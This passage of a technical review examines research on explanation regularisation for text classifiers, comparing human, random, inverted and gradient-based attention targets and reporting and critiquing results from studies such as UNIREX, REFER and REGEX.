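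Joint training barely did this. With rollout, the explanation loss stopped at 0.064, twice the 0.032 reached by training on the explanation loss alone. The researchers had chosen λ for good classification. Larger values lowered the explanation loss but raised the classification loss, especially with rollout.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore also used constrained training, which minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a strict limit. Guiding attention still had little effect on most other attributions. Guiding rollout raised agreement for all of them, with DecompX rising from 57.5 to 81.3. Applying the constraint to gradient × input raised its agreement to 81.5 but lowered F1 on Movies from 91.0 to 75.8.

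That fall is larger than compliance usually causes. The standard deviation was 15.1 points, and only about one run in three reduced both losses, so the researchers had to train extra models. Constrained rollout gives steadier evidence. It lowered average F1 by roughly 1.5 to 3 points on SST and all four out-of-domain review sets, so relying more on the highlights seems to have reduced performance modestly.

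Joint training with attention improved the average out-of-domain scores, but mainly by producing fewer bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Joshi and colleagues' gains may also partly reflect a few poor baseline runs. Their three runs gave a gain of 5.7 points on Movies, but 15 runs with the same type of model, training data, guided attribution and distance gave a gain of 0.1 points. Agreement with the highlights did not predict which classifiers would do well on new data.

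This study covers one pretrained model and one task, and its SST rationales come from a heuristic. It also uses attributions, which can be wrong, to infer what the classifier relies on. A more direct test would be to remove the words that humans highlighted from each text and check whether the regularised classifier loses more confidence than the ordinary one.

### Supervised attention for hate speech

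*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* presents a more favourable picture of guided attention. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues guided one head in the ninth layer, using squared error and a weight called α, which plays the role of λ. They applied the loss only to hateful and offensive posts with highlights. These are some of their results on HateXplain:

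| α | Accuracy | Classification F1 | Token F1 with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 0.671 | 0.122 |
| 0.05 | 67.9% | 0.670 | 0.540 |
| 1 | 68.9% | 0.685 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 69.5% | 0.683 | 0.648 |
| 100 | 70.0% | 0.694 | 0.678 |

Even a very small weight more than quadrupled agreement with the highlights, while accuracy changed little. The standard deviation of accuracy over five runs at α = 10 was 0.7 points. Guiding any of the 12 heads in the layer worked about equally well, with token F1 between 0.648 and 0.657. This is what we would expect if training can easily align a single head with the highlights while the other 143 continue as before.

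Eilertsen and colleagues tested faithfulness with the supervised attention rather than an independent attribution. Removing the tokens with the most attention lowered the predicted probability by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 published for attention in ordinary BERT. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. They reported these metrics only for α = 10, so it is unclear how much the explanation loss changed them.

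On Portuguese Instagram comments, the supervised attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP, both applied to a classifier built on the same pretrained model. The selections may differ in length, but the large gap gives little reason to think the supervised attention found the most influential words.

### Training with tokens removed

A classifier cannot hide its use of a token in a lower layer if the token is missing from the input. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, build such removals into training. An extractor scores the tokens, and the system adds three losses to the classification loss:

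- The plausibility loss is high when the extractor's scores differ from the human highlights.
- The sufficiency loss is high when the classifier does worse with only the top-scoring tokens than with the full text.
- The comprehensiveness loss is high when the classifier does almost as well without those tokens.

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses stop falling beyond a set margin. Without that limit, the classifier could keep lowering the comprehensiveness loss by becoming more and more wrong about texts with tokens removed.

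Choosing the top tokens has no useful gradient, so a separate extractor learns only from the human highlights, and the classifier adapts to the tokens the extractor chooses. In another version, the extractor and classifier share an encoder, so every loss affects both. The table shows results on SST, averaged over three runs. Agreement is the area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100.

| System | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement | Accuracy |
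|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 | 93.8% |
| Separate extractor, plausibility only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 84.4 | 94.9% |
| Separate extractor, all losses | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8% |
| Shared encoder, no sufficiency loss | 0.350 | 0.310 | 82.8 | 93.6% |
| Shared encoder, no comprehensiveness loss | 0.166 | 0.152 | 83.7 | 94.2% |
| Shared encoder, all losses | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7% |

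With the plausibility loss alone, the extractor learned to imitate the annotators, but its rationales were hardly more faithful than those from integrated gradients. The contrast was greater on Movies, where agreement with the annotators reached 94.3 but comprehensiveness was only 0.024. Repeated evidence in long reviews may partly explain the low score. Adding the faithfulness losses raised comprehensiveness to 0.283, with a standard deviation of 0.217.

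Dropping the sufficiency loss gave the best comprehensiveness but made sufficiency worse than for the ordinary classifier. Using both losses gave the best sufficiency. However, with a separate extractor, adding both losses lowered classification scores on all five datasets by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

Chan and colleagues tested faithfulness on the extractor's own selections, using the same two metrics that the losses target, and did not check the trained extractors against an independent attribution. The classifier may have learned to become less confident whenever tokens are missing, which would raise comprehensiveness for almost any selection. Removing the same number of random tokens from that classifier's input would test for this.

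In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) also train the extractor on the faithfulness losses. They estimate a gradient by comparing the tokens selected under the current scores with those selected after a small change to the scores that should reduce the loss. They tested the method on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

| Dataset and added losses | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 with highlights | Classification score |
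|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, plausibility | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.791 | 87.8 |
| e-SNLI, faithfulness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.444 | 90.7 |
| e-SNLI, both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.813 | 91.1 |
| CoS-E, plausibility | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.699 | 61.4 |
| CoS-E, faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 63.2 |
| CoS-E, both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.688 | 64.2 |

On e-SNLI, combining the losses gave the best classification and agreement while reducing faithfulness only slightly. On CoS-E, the combination had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three. The sufficiency scores of exactly zero are surprising for a classifier that reads the full text. Select-then-predict models get that score automatically, so the zeros may reflect how the researchers calculated sufficiency.

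As with UNIREX, the faithfulness scores are for the system's own extractor. Regularisation improved these scores on new data too, but did not improve accuracy. When Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, regularisation raised comprehensiveness from 0.212 to 0.310, while accuracy fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. On HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%.

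Joshi and colleagues found gains of up to nine points on MNLI. But their unregularised classifier scored 76.2 on e-SNLI, compared with 90.5 here, although both teams used BigBird. Highlights may help more when a classifier has not yet learned the task well.

### Rationales as extra training texts

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses highlights without an explanation loss. Its classifiers identify from a pathology report which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. Specialists had highlighted the evidence in 87,252 training reports, usually a phrase of about 14 words in a report of nearly 600. The researchers added each of the 96,679 highlighted passages to the training data as a separate text with the report's label. In preliminary tests, this had worked better than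 using the highlights as token labels or attention masks.

They compared this with adding the same number of new labelled reports. Macro F1 in the table weights every cancer site equally, however rare.

| Training data | Standard model: accuracy | Standard model: macro F1 | Phrase-attention model: accuracy | Phrase-attention model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
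| Plus rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Plus new reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

New reports helped more than rationales on every measure. But they contain far more text, and the rationales only repeat passages already in the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the highlighted words. It does address the practical choice between highlighting old reports and labelling new ones. Keeping only rationales with good sufficiency gave inconsistent results, in line with Kamp and colleagues' doubts about using that metric to choose training highlights.

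Metzner and colleagues measured explainability by how much of the human rationale the model's explanation covered, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Training on rationales did only slightly better on this measure than training on new reports, and they recommend labelling more reports if the aim is accuracy. Joshi and colleagues, however, found that an hour of highlighting improved out-of-domain performance more than an hour of labelling. The two findings are compatible because the clinical test reports came from the same cancer registries as the training reports.

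## Replacing the human target with random, inverted or gradient-based ones

Researchers test whether the annotators' choice of words matters in explanation regularisation by keeping the explanation loss and changing its target. Nobody appears to have trained the same classifier towards each of the human, random, inverted and gradient-based targets, so we have to compare them using results from overlapping studies.

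### Human and random targets

Herrewijnen and colleagues say they were the first to use random tokens as a baseline target. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model with a modified attention mechanism, on IMDb (the Movies reviews), SST, HateXplain and VAST, a set of online comments for or against a topic. They used 100, 200, 500 or all of the training texts, with three random seeds for each setting. The target guided the attention in the last layer. They tried the four distances described in the previous section and a fifth loss, attention mass, which adds up the attention on unhighlighted tokens.

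They drew the random tokens from outside the human highlights where possible, so their random target is close to an inverted target with the same number of tokens as the highlights. An average SST snippet has 22 tokens, 10 of them highlighted, so the draw takes 10 of the other 12. In IMDb, annotators highlighted about 33 of 489 tokens, so even a draw from the whole review would have included only about two highlighted tokens.

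The table gives macro F1 on test texts from the same dataset. The scores for random and human targets are averages over the five losses.

| Model and dataset | Training texts | No target | Random target | Human target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| BERT, IMDb | 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| BERT, IMDb | 1,472 (all) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| BERT, SST | 200 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
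| BERT, SST | 6,541 (all) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa, SST | 500 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| DeBERTa, HateXplain | 500 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| DeBERTa, HateXplain | 14,102 (all) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With 500 IMDb reviews for training, random targets produced most of the gain that human targets did, both in and out of domain. BERT trained on those reviews had an average F1 on Yelp of 0.53 without a target, 0.74 with random targets and 0.76 with human ones.

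Human targets kept a small advantage. They scored higher in 25 of the 40 pairs of BERT results on IMDb and SST and lower in 10, with an average lead of about two points. The gap was larger for DeBERTa on 500 HateXplain posts, but the random-target scores there had standard deviations of up to 0.19.

Some of the classifiers without a target had barely learned the task. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a macro F1 of about 0.33 on two balanced classes, so 0.37 on SST is only slightly better. The automatic search for training settings may partly explain this. For 100 SST snippets and no target, it set the learning rate to 0.0000001, at least a hundred times lower than most of the rates it set elsewhere. For 200 snippets and KL divergence, the rate was ten times lower still, and the human and random targets scored only 0.46 and 0.47.

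Herrewijnen and colleagues also list only one learning rate and one λ for each combination of loss, dataset and training size, so they may not have tuned these separately for the human and random targets.

The human and random targets were also more alike than they sound. The researchers used a softmax to turn the highlights into fractions, as Mathew and colleagues did. For an average IMDb review, this leaves 84% of the target attention outside the human rationale, and the two targets agree on about 90% of the attention, compared with 56% for an average SST snippet. Similar results on IMDb are therefore less surprising for the losses that compare attention with these fractions.

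Another control used a loss that spreads attention over all tokens, and it did no better than having no target. But for DeBERTa on IMDb, the factor that scales this loss rounds to zero, so the loss may have had almost no effect. The result is therefore only limited evidence that an extra loss isn't enough by itself.

An explanation loss could also lower performance. When DeBERTa was trained on all the IMDb reviews without a target, its F1 on a set of product reviews was 0.64. Training with a KL divergence loss lowered this to 0.40 with the human target and 0.37 with the random one.

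The results for the other two datasets are less useful. The published table of BERT's HateXplain scores is identical to the SST table, which must be a mistake, and the VAST test set has only 21 comments. The evidence about BERT therefore comes mainly from film reviews.

### The shuffled-label test

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the explanation loss acts as noise, and tested this by shuffling the labels of the training texts. Nothing in a text then predicts its label, so a classifier can lower its training loss only by memorising individual texts.

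Without a target, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The researchers then added squared error to BERT's training and absolute error to DeBERTa's. Neither model converged, and the loss curves for human and random targets looked similar.

This supports the view that the explanation loss hinders memorisation whatever the target contains, but it is weaker evidence that noise is the reason. Human highlights are not noise, and a classifier that must also match a target attention pattern has less freedom to fit the labels. A heavily weighted explanation loss could also slow memorisation by outweighing the classification loss. Comparing the explanation loss with a lower learning rate or an ordinary method of reducing overfitting would help to tell these explanations apart.

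Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the largest gains, because a classifier that scores 0.37 on SST has probably failed to learn the task. In such cases, the extra loss or the settings chosen for it may have made training more stable.

### Planted punctuation cues

Human targets had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted exclamation and question marks as a shortcut in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 IMDb reviews. They excluded both marks from the random targets, so human and random targets both drew attention away from the shortcut. Only the human targets also drew attention towards words that expressed an opinion.

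These are BERT's F1 scores with squared error, averaged over three runs:

| Reviews with cues | Test reviews | No target | Random target | Human target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Flipped cues | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | Original punctuation | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Flipped cues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 50% | Original punctuation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | Flipped cues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
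| 75% | Original punctuation | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

With cues in 75% of the training reviews, the human target raised F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while the random target barely changed it. But the human target did not stop the classifier from following the punctuation. On flipped cues, even the best result in the table is well below the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing. The classifier trained on 75% altered reviews learned to use the words when the cue was missing, but it still followed the cue when the two conflicted.

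On unaltered reviews, the advantage of human targets over random ones depended on the loss. At 75%, human targets scored 0.82 against 0.62 for random ones with KL divergence, and 0.78 against 0.43 with absolute error. The scores were closer with attention mass, at 0.64 and 0.59. With order loss, the human target scored 0.76 and the random one 0.77, both far above the classifier without a target.

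DeBERTa was less vulnerable to the cues. Even at 75%, it scored 0.88 without any target on unaltered reviews. On flipped cues, absolute error raised its F1 from 0.05 to 0.20 with random targets and to 0.37 with human targets, but the standard deviation with human targets was 0.24. DeBERTa's squared-error scores are identical for human and random targets, so one set may be a copy of the other.

The variation between runs is also uncertain. In every row of the detailed results, unaltered reviews and reviews with the planted cue have the same standard deviation, so these values may be copies too. BERT's gap of 0.26 at 75% is large, and two other losses point the same way, but these are averages of only three runs on one artificial shortcut.

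### Attention and SHAP scores

Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked the classifiers with SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution from the effects of removing different groups of tokens. They used Ferreira and colleagues' measure of agreement with the highlights, but on a scale from 0 to 1, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

When BERT was trained on all of SST with KL divergence, the human target raised the attention's agreement with the highlights from 0.49 to 0.83. Agreement between SHAP scores and the highlights fell from 0.64 to 0.61, the same as with the random target. Across the experiments, SHAP agreement tended to rise with classification performance but not with attention agreement. This fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that guiding top-layer attention hardly changes most other attributions.

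SHAP agreement can miss real changes in a classifier. In the 75% cue experiment, the human target greatly improved BERT's labels for unaltered reviews, but SHAP agreement rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. A flat SHAP score is therefore weak evidence that the target did not change what the classifier relied on.

### Inverted targets

In *BERT, but Better*, a master's thesis supervised by Nguyen and Herrewijnen, Pieke (2023) trained BERT with an inverted target, which marked every word that annotators had not highlighted. He compared this with a human target and with no target, using squared error and six random seeds. He trained the sentiment classifiers on 1,200 IMDb reviews and the emotion classifiers on 300 texts from the Hummingbird dataset. The out-of-domain data for emotions came from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments. The table shows accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for emotions, both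 out of 100, with standard deviations.

| Test data | No target | Human target | Inverted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 82.8 ± 3.2 | 84.6 ± 2.4 | 86.0 ± 0.1 |
| Yelp | 95.0 ± 0.8 | 96.0 ± 0.6 | 95.1 ± 0.6 |
| BeerAdvocate | 65.0 ± 1.9 | 65.6 ± 1.6 | 63.8 ± 0.9 |
| Hummingbird | 46.2 ± 3.3 | 45.4 ± 4.9 | 34.7 ± 17.3 |
| GoEmotions | 39.8 ± 4.6 | 40.5 ± 7.1 | 36.2 ± 5.8 |

On IMDb, the inverted target had the highest average accuracy. Agreement between attention and the highlights was 0.66 without a target, 0.77 with the human target and 0.35 with the inverted target, which usually gave highlighted words less attention than unhighlighted ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this thesis as evidence that a classifier can improve when training steers its attention away from informative tokens.

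The human target did better than the inverted one on both out-of-domain review sets. Its lead on Yelp is about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive, but Pieke made many comparisons and did no significance tests. With 200 or fewer training reviews, human and inverted targets both gave substantially higher accuracy than no target, but this advantage disappeared at about 400 reviews.

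The emotion results do not follow this pattern. The inverted target did worst on both datasets, and its standard deviation of 17.3 on Hummingbird suggests that some runs failed. With 100 training texts, the classifier without a target clearly did best.

As Pieke acknowledges, inversion also changes the size of the target. Annotators highlighted about 10% of the words in an IMDb review, so the inverted target marks about 90%. Dividing attention equally among those words is close to dividing it equally among all of them. The IMDb result may therefore show that spreading attention out is harmless, rather than that unhighlighted words are useful. The random targets in Herrewijnen and colleagues' experiments mostly avoid this problem because they usually match the size of the human rationale.

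Pieke's fourth classifier was trained only on the highlighted words, with no attention target. It reached 66.0% on IMDb, with a recall of just 31% for positive reviews. Metzner and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the highlighted passages of pathology reports. These classifiers' attention overlapped less with the human highlights than that of classifiers trained on full reports, or even on reports without the highlighted passages. Training on the highlighted words alone evidently doesn't teach a classifier to find them in a longer text.

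### Targets from integrated gradients

A gradient-based target needs no annotators because it comes from a classifier. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, recompute the target as training proceeds:

1. They use integrated gradients to score each token's influence on the correct label. Instead of adding up the scores within a token's embedding, they take the square root of the sum of their squares.
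2. They mask the lowest-scoring tokens. Masking 15% to 20% of the text worked best.
3. They add a KL divergence loss that pulls the attention towards the integrated gradients scores, for both the original text and the masked copy.

The full method, REGEX, also makes the classifier more robust. One extra loss penalises large gradients. Another trains the classifier to resist small changes to the embeddings, chosen to alter the output most.

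The next table shows how faithful two attribution methods were to BERT classifiers for SST after different kinds of training. Both metrics are normalised, so higher is better.

| Training | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Gradient-based target only | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
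| Robustness training only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement came from the robustness training. Without it, the gradient-based target hardly changed sufficiency and lowered comprehensiveness below that of the ordinary classifier. Adding the target to robustness training improved the results somewhat further, mainly DeepLift's scores.

Li and colleagues also built the target from other attributions. With gradient × input, sufficiency fell to 0.58 for scaled attention and 0.54 for DeepLift, but comprehensiveness for scaled attention rose slightly to 0.58. Targets built from plain gradients or DeepLift gave results closer to those from integrated gradients, and no attribution was best on every measure.

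How they combined the scores within each token often mattered more. When they averaged the scores instead, the sufficiency of scaled attention with integrated gradients fell from 0.68 to 0.47. Positive and negative scores can cancel in an average, so an influential token may look unimportant and be masked.

The full method did more than make the classifier sensitive to missing words. On SST, DeepLift's comprehensiveness exceeded that of random tokens by 0.06 with ordinary training and by 0.30 with REGEX. But the method did not make classifiers generally more accurate, as F1 on full texts fell in 9 of the 12 out-of-domain tests, by up to 3.6 points. Li and colleagues did not train towards random scores, so even the modest contribution of the gradient-based target may not depend on which tokens it scores highly.

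Taking the target from the classifier itself is also circular. If a classifier relies on exclamation marks, integrated gradients should give them high scores, and the loss will then pull more attention towards them. A gradient-based target could therefore strengthen a shortcut that a human target works against.

### Mixing gradients with a language model's scores

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) raises the same concern about inherited bias and adds scores from a larger model. The task is to recognise a user's intent from a short request. The datasets are HWU64, Banking77 and Clinc150, where the number in each name is how many intents are possible.

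The experiment compares three sources for the target. Integrated gradients come from a RoBERTa classifier already trained on the task. LIME scores come from Llama-3-8B. The third source, CAP, also masks words and records how Llama's probability for the correct label changes, but its prompt lists all the labels, which should favour words that distinguish similar intents, such as "check" in a request to check an alarm rather than set one. A new RoBERTa classifier then trains with a squared-error loss that pulls its own integrated gradients towards the target.

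The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three columns use five training examples per intent, and the last two use all of Banking77's training data. GPT-4o wrote the adversarial test requests by adding keywords from another intent or replacing the original keywords with them.

| Target | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 | Banking77, all data | Banking77, all data, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
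| None | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 70.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 | 93.0 | 77.9 |
| LIME | 77.1 | 78.5 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 75.9 |
| CAP | 76.6 | 78.8 | 89.2 | 93.4 | 78.2 |
| All three combined | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 85.0 |

With five examples per intent, the three single sources differed by at most 0.6 points, although one came from a small classifier's gradients and the others from a much larger language model. Either the words from all three were useful, or the extra loss helped regardless of the words. A random target would show which, but the experiment included neither a random target nor a human one.

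The combined target had a larger advantage on adversarial requests, but the keywords for those requests came from CAP's scores, which favours targets that contain CAP. Replacing a keyword can also change what a request means, so the original label may no longer be correct. The gain with integrated gradients, from 70.3% to 77.9%, is easier to interpret because its scores were not used to choose the keywords.

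### Gradient-chosen and annotator-chosen words in distillation

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, directly compared gradient-chosen and human-chosen words in distillation, a different kind of training in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Mistral-7B, wrote a short explanation for the correct answer to each question. The students learned to produce the answer followed by some or all of the explanation.

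The researchers used integrated gradients from a fine-tuned GPT-2 to choose 15 tokens from each explanation, which averaged 36 tokens. They also paid crowd workers to choose up to 15 words that were necessary to answer the question. This part of the experiment used about 2,000 examples from QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical relationships. The table shows the students' accuracy on QuaRel in per cent.

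| Text after the answer in training | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| Full explanation | 71.0 | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| Gradient-chosen tokens | 71.3 | 82.7 | 79.0 |
| Annotator-chosen words | 67.1 | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| Words similar to the answer | 59.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 |

Gradient-chosen tokens did about four points better than annotator-chosen words for all three students. They worked just as well in random order, so the students did not need coherent sentences. Words that merely resembled the answer gave little or no benefit, which suggests that the content of the selected words mattered.

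Length may explain part of the gap. The annotators chose 59% of the gradient-chosen tokens, and 73% of the tokens they chose were also in the gradient selection, which implies that they chose roughly a fifth fewer tokens overall.

Wadhwa and colleagues came closest to a random control in a separate test, where they masked random tokens in the explanations. Students still gained from the remaining tokens until more than about 60% of the tokens were masked. Choosing 15 tokens out of 36 leaves out 58%, so a random selection of that size might have helped too. But students in the masking test also had to learn to produce the mask tokens, so the two results are hard to compare.

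This is only indirect evidence about text classifiers, because the students learned to write words from the teacher's explanation rather than attend to words in the input. All three students also received tokens chosen with GPT-2's gradients, so the signal for Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B came from another model.

For classifiers that read the whole text, gradient-based targets have not been compared with random ones. The reviews with planted punctuation would suit this comparison, because a target taken from a classifier that had learned the shortcut should do worse on them than a random target that excludes the punctuation.
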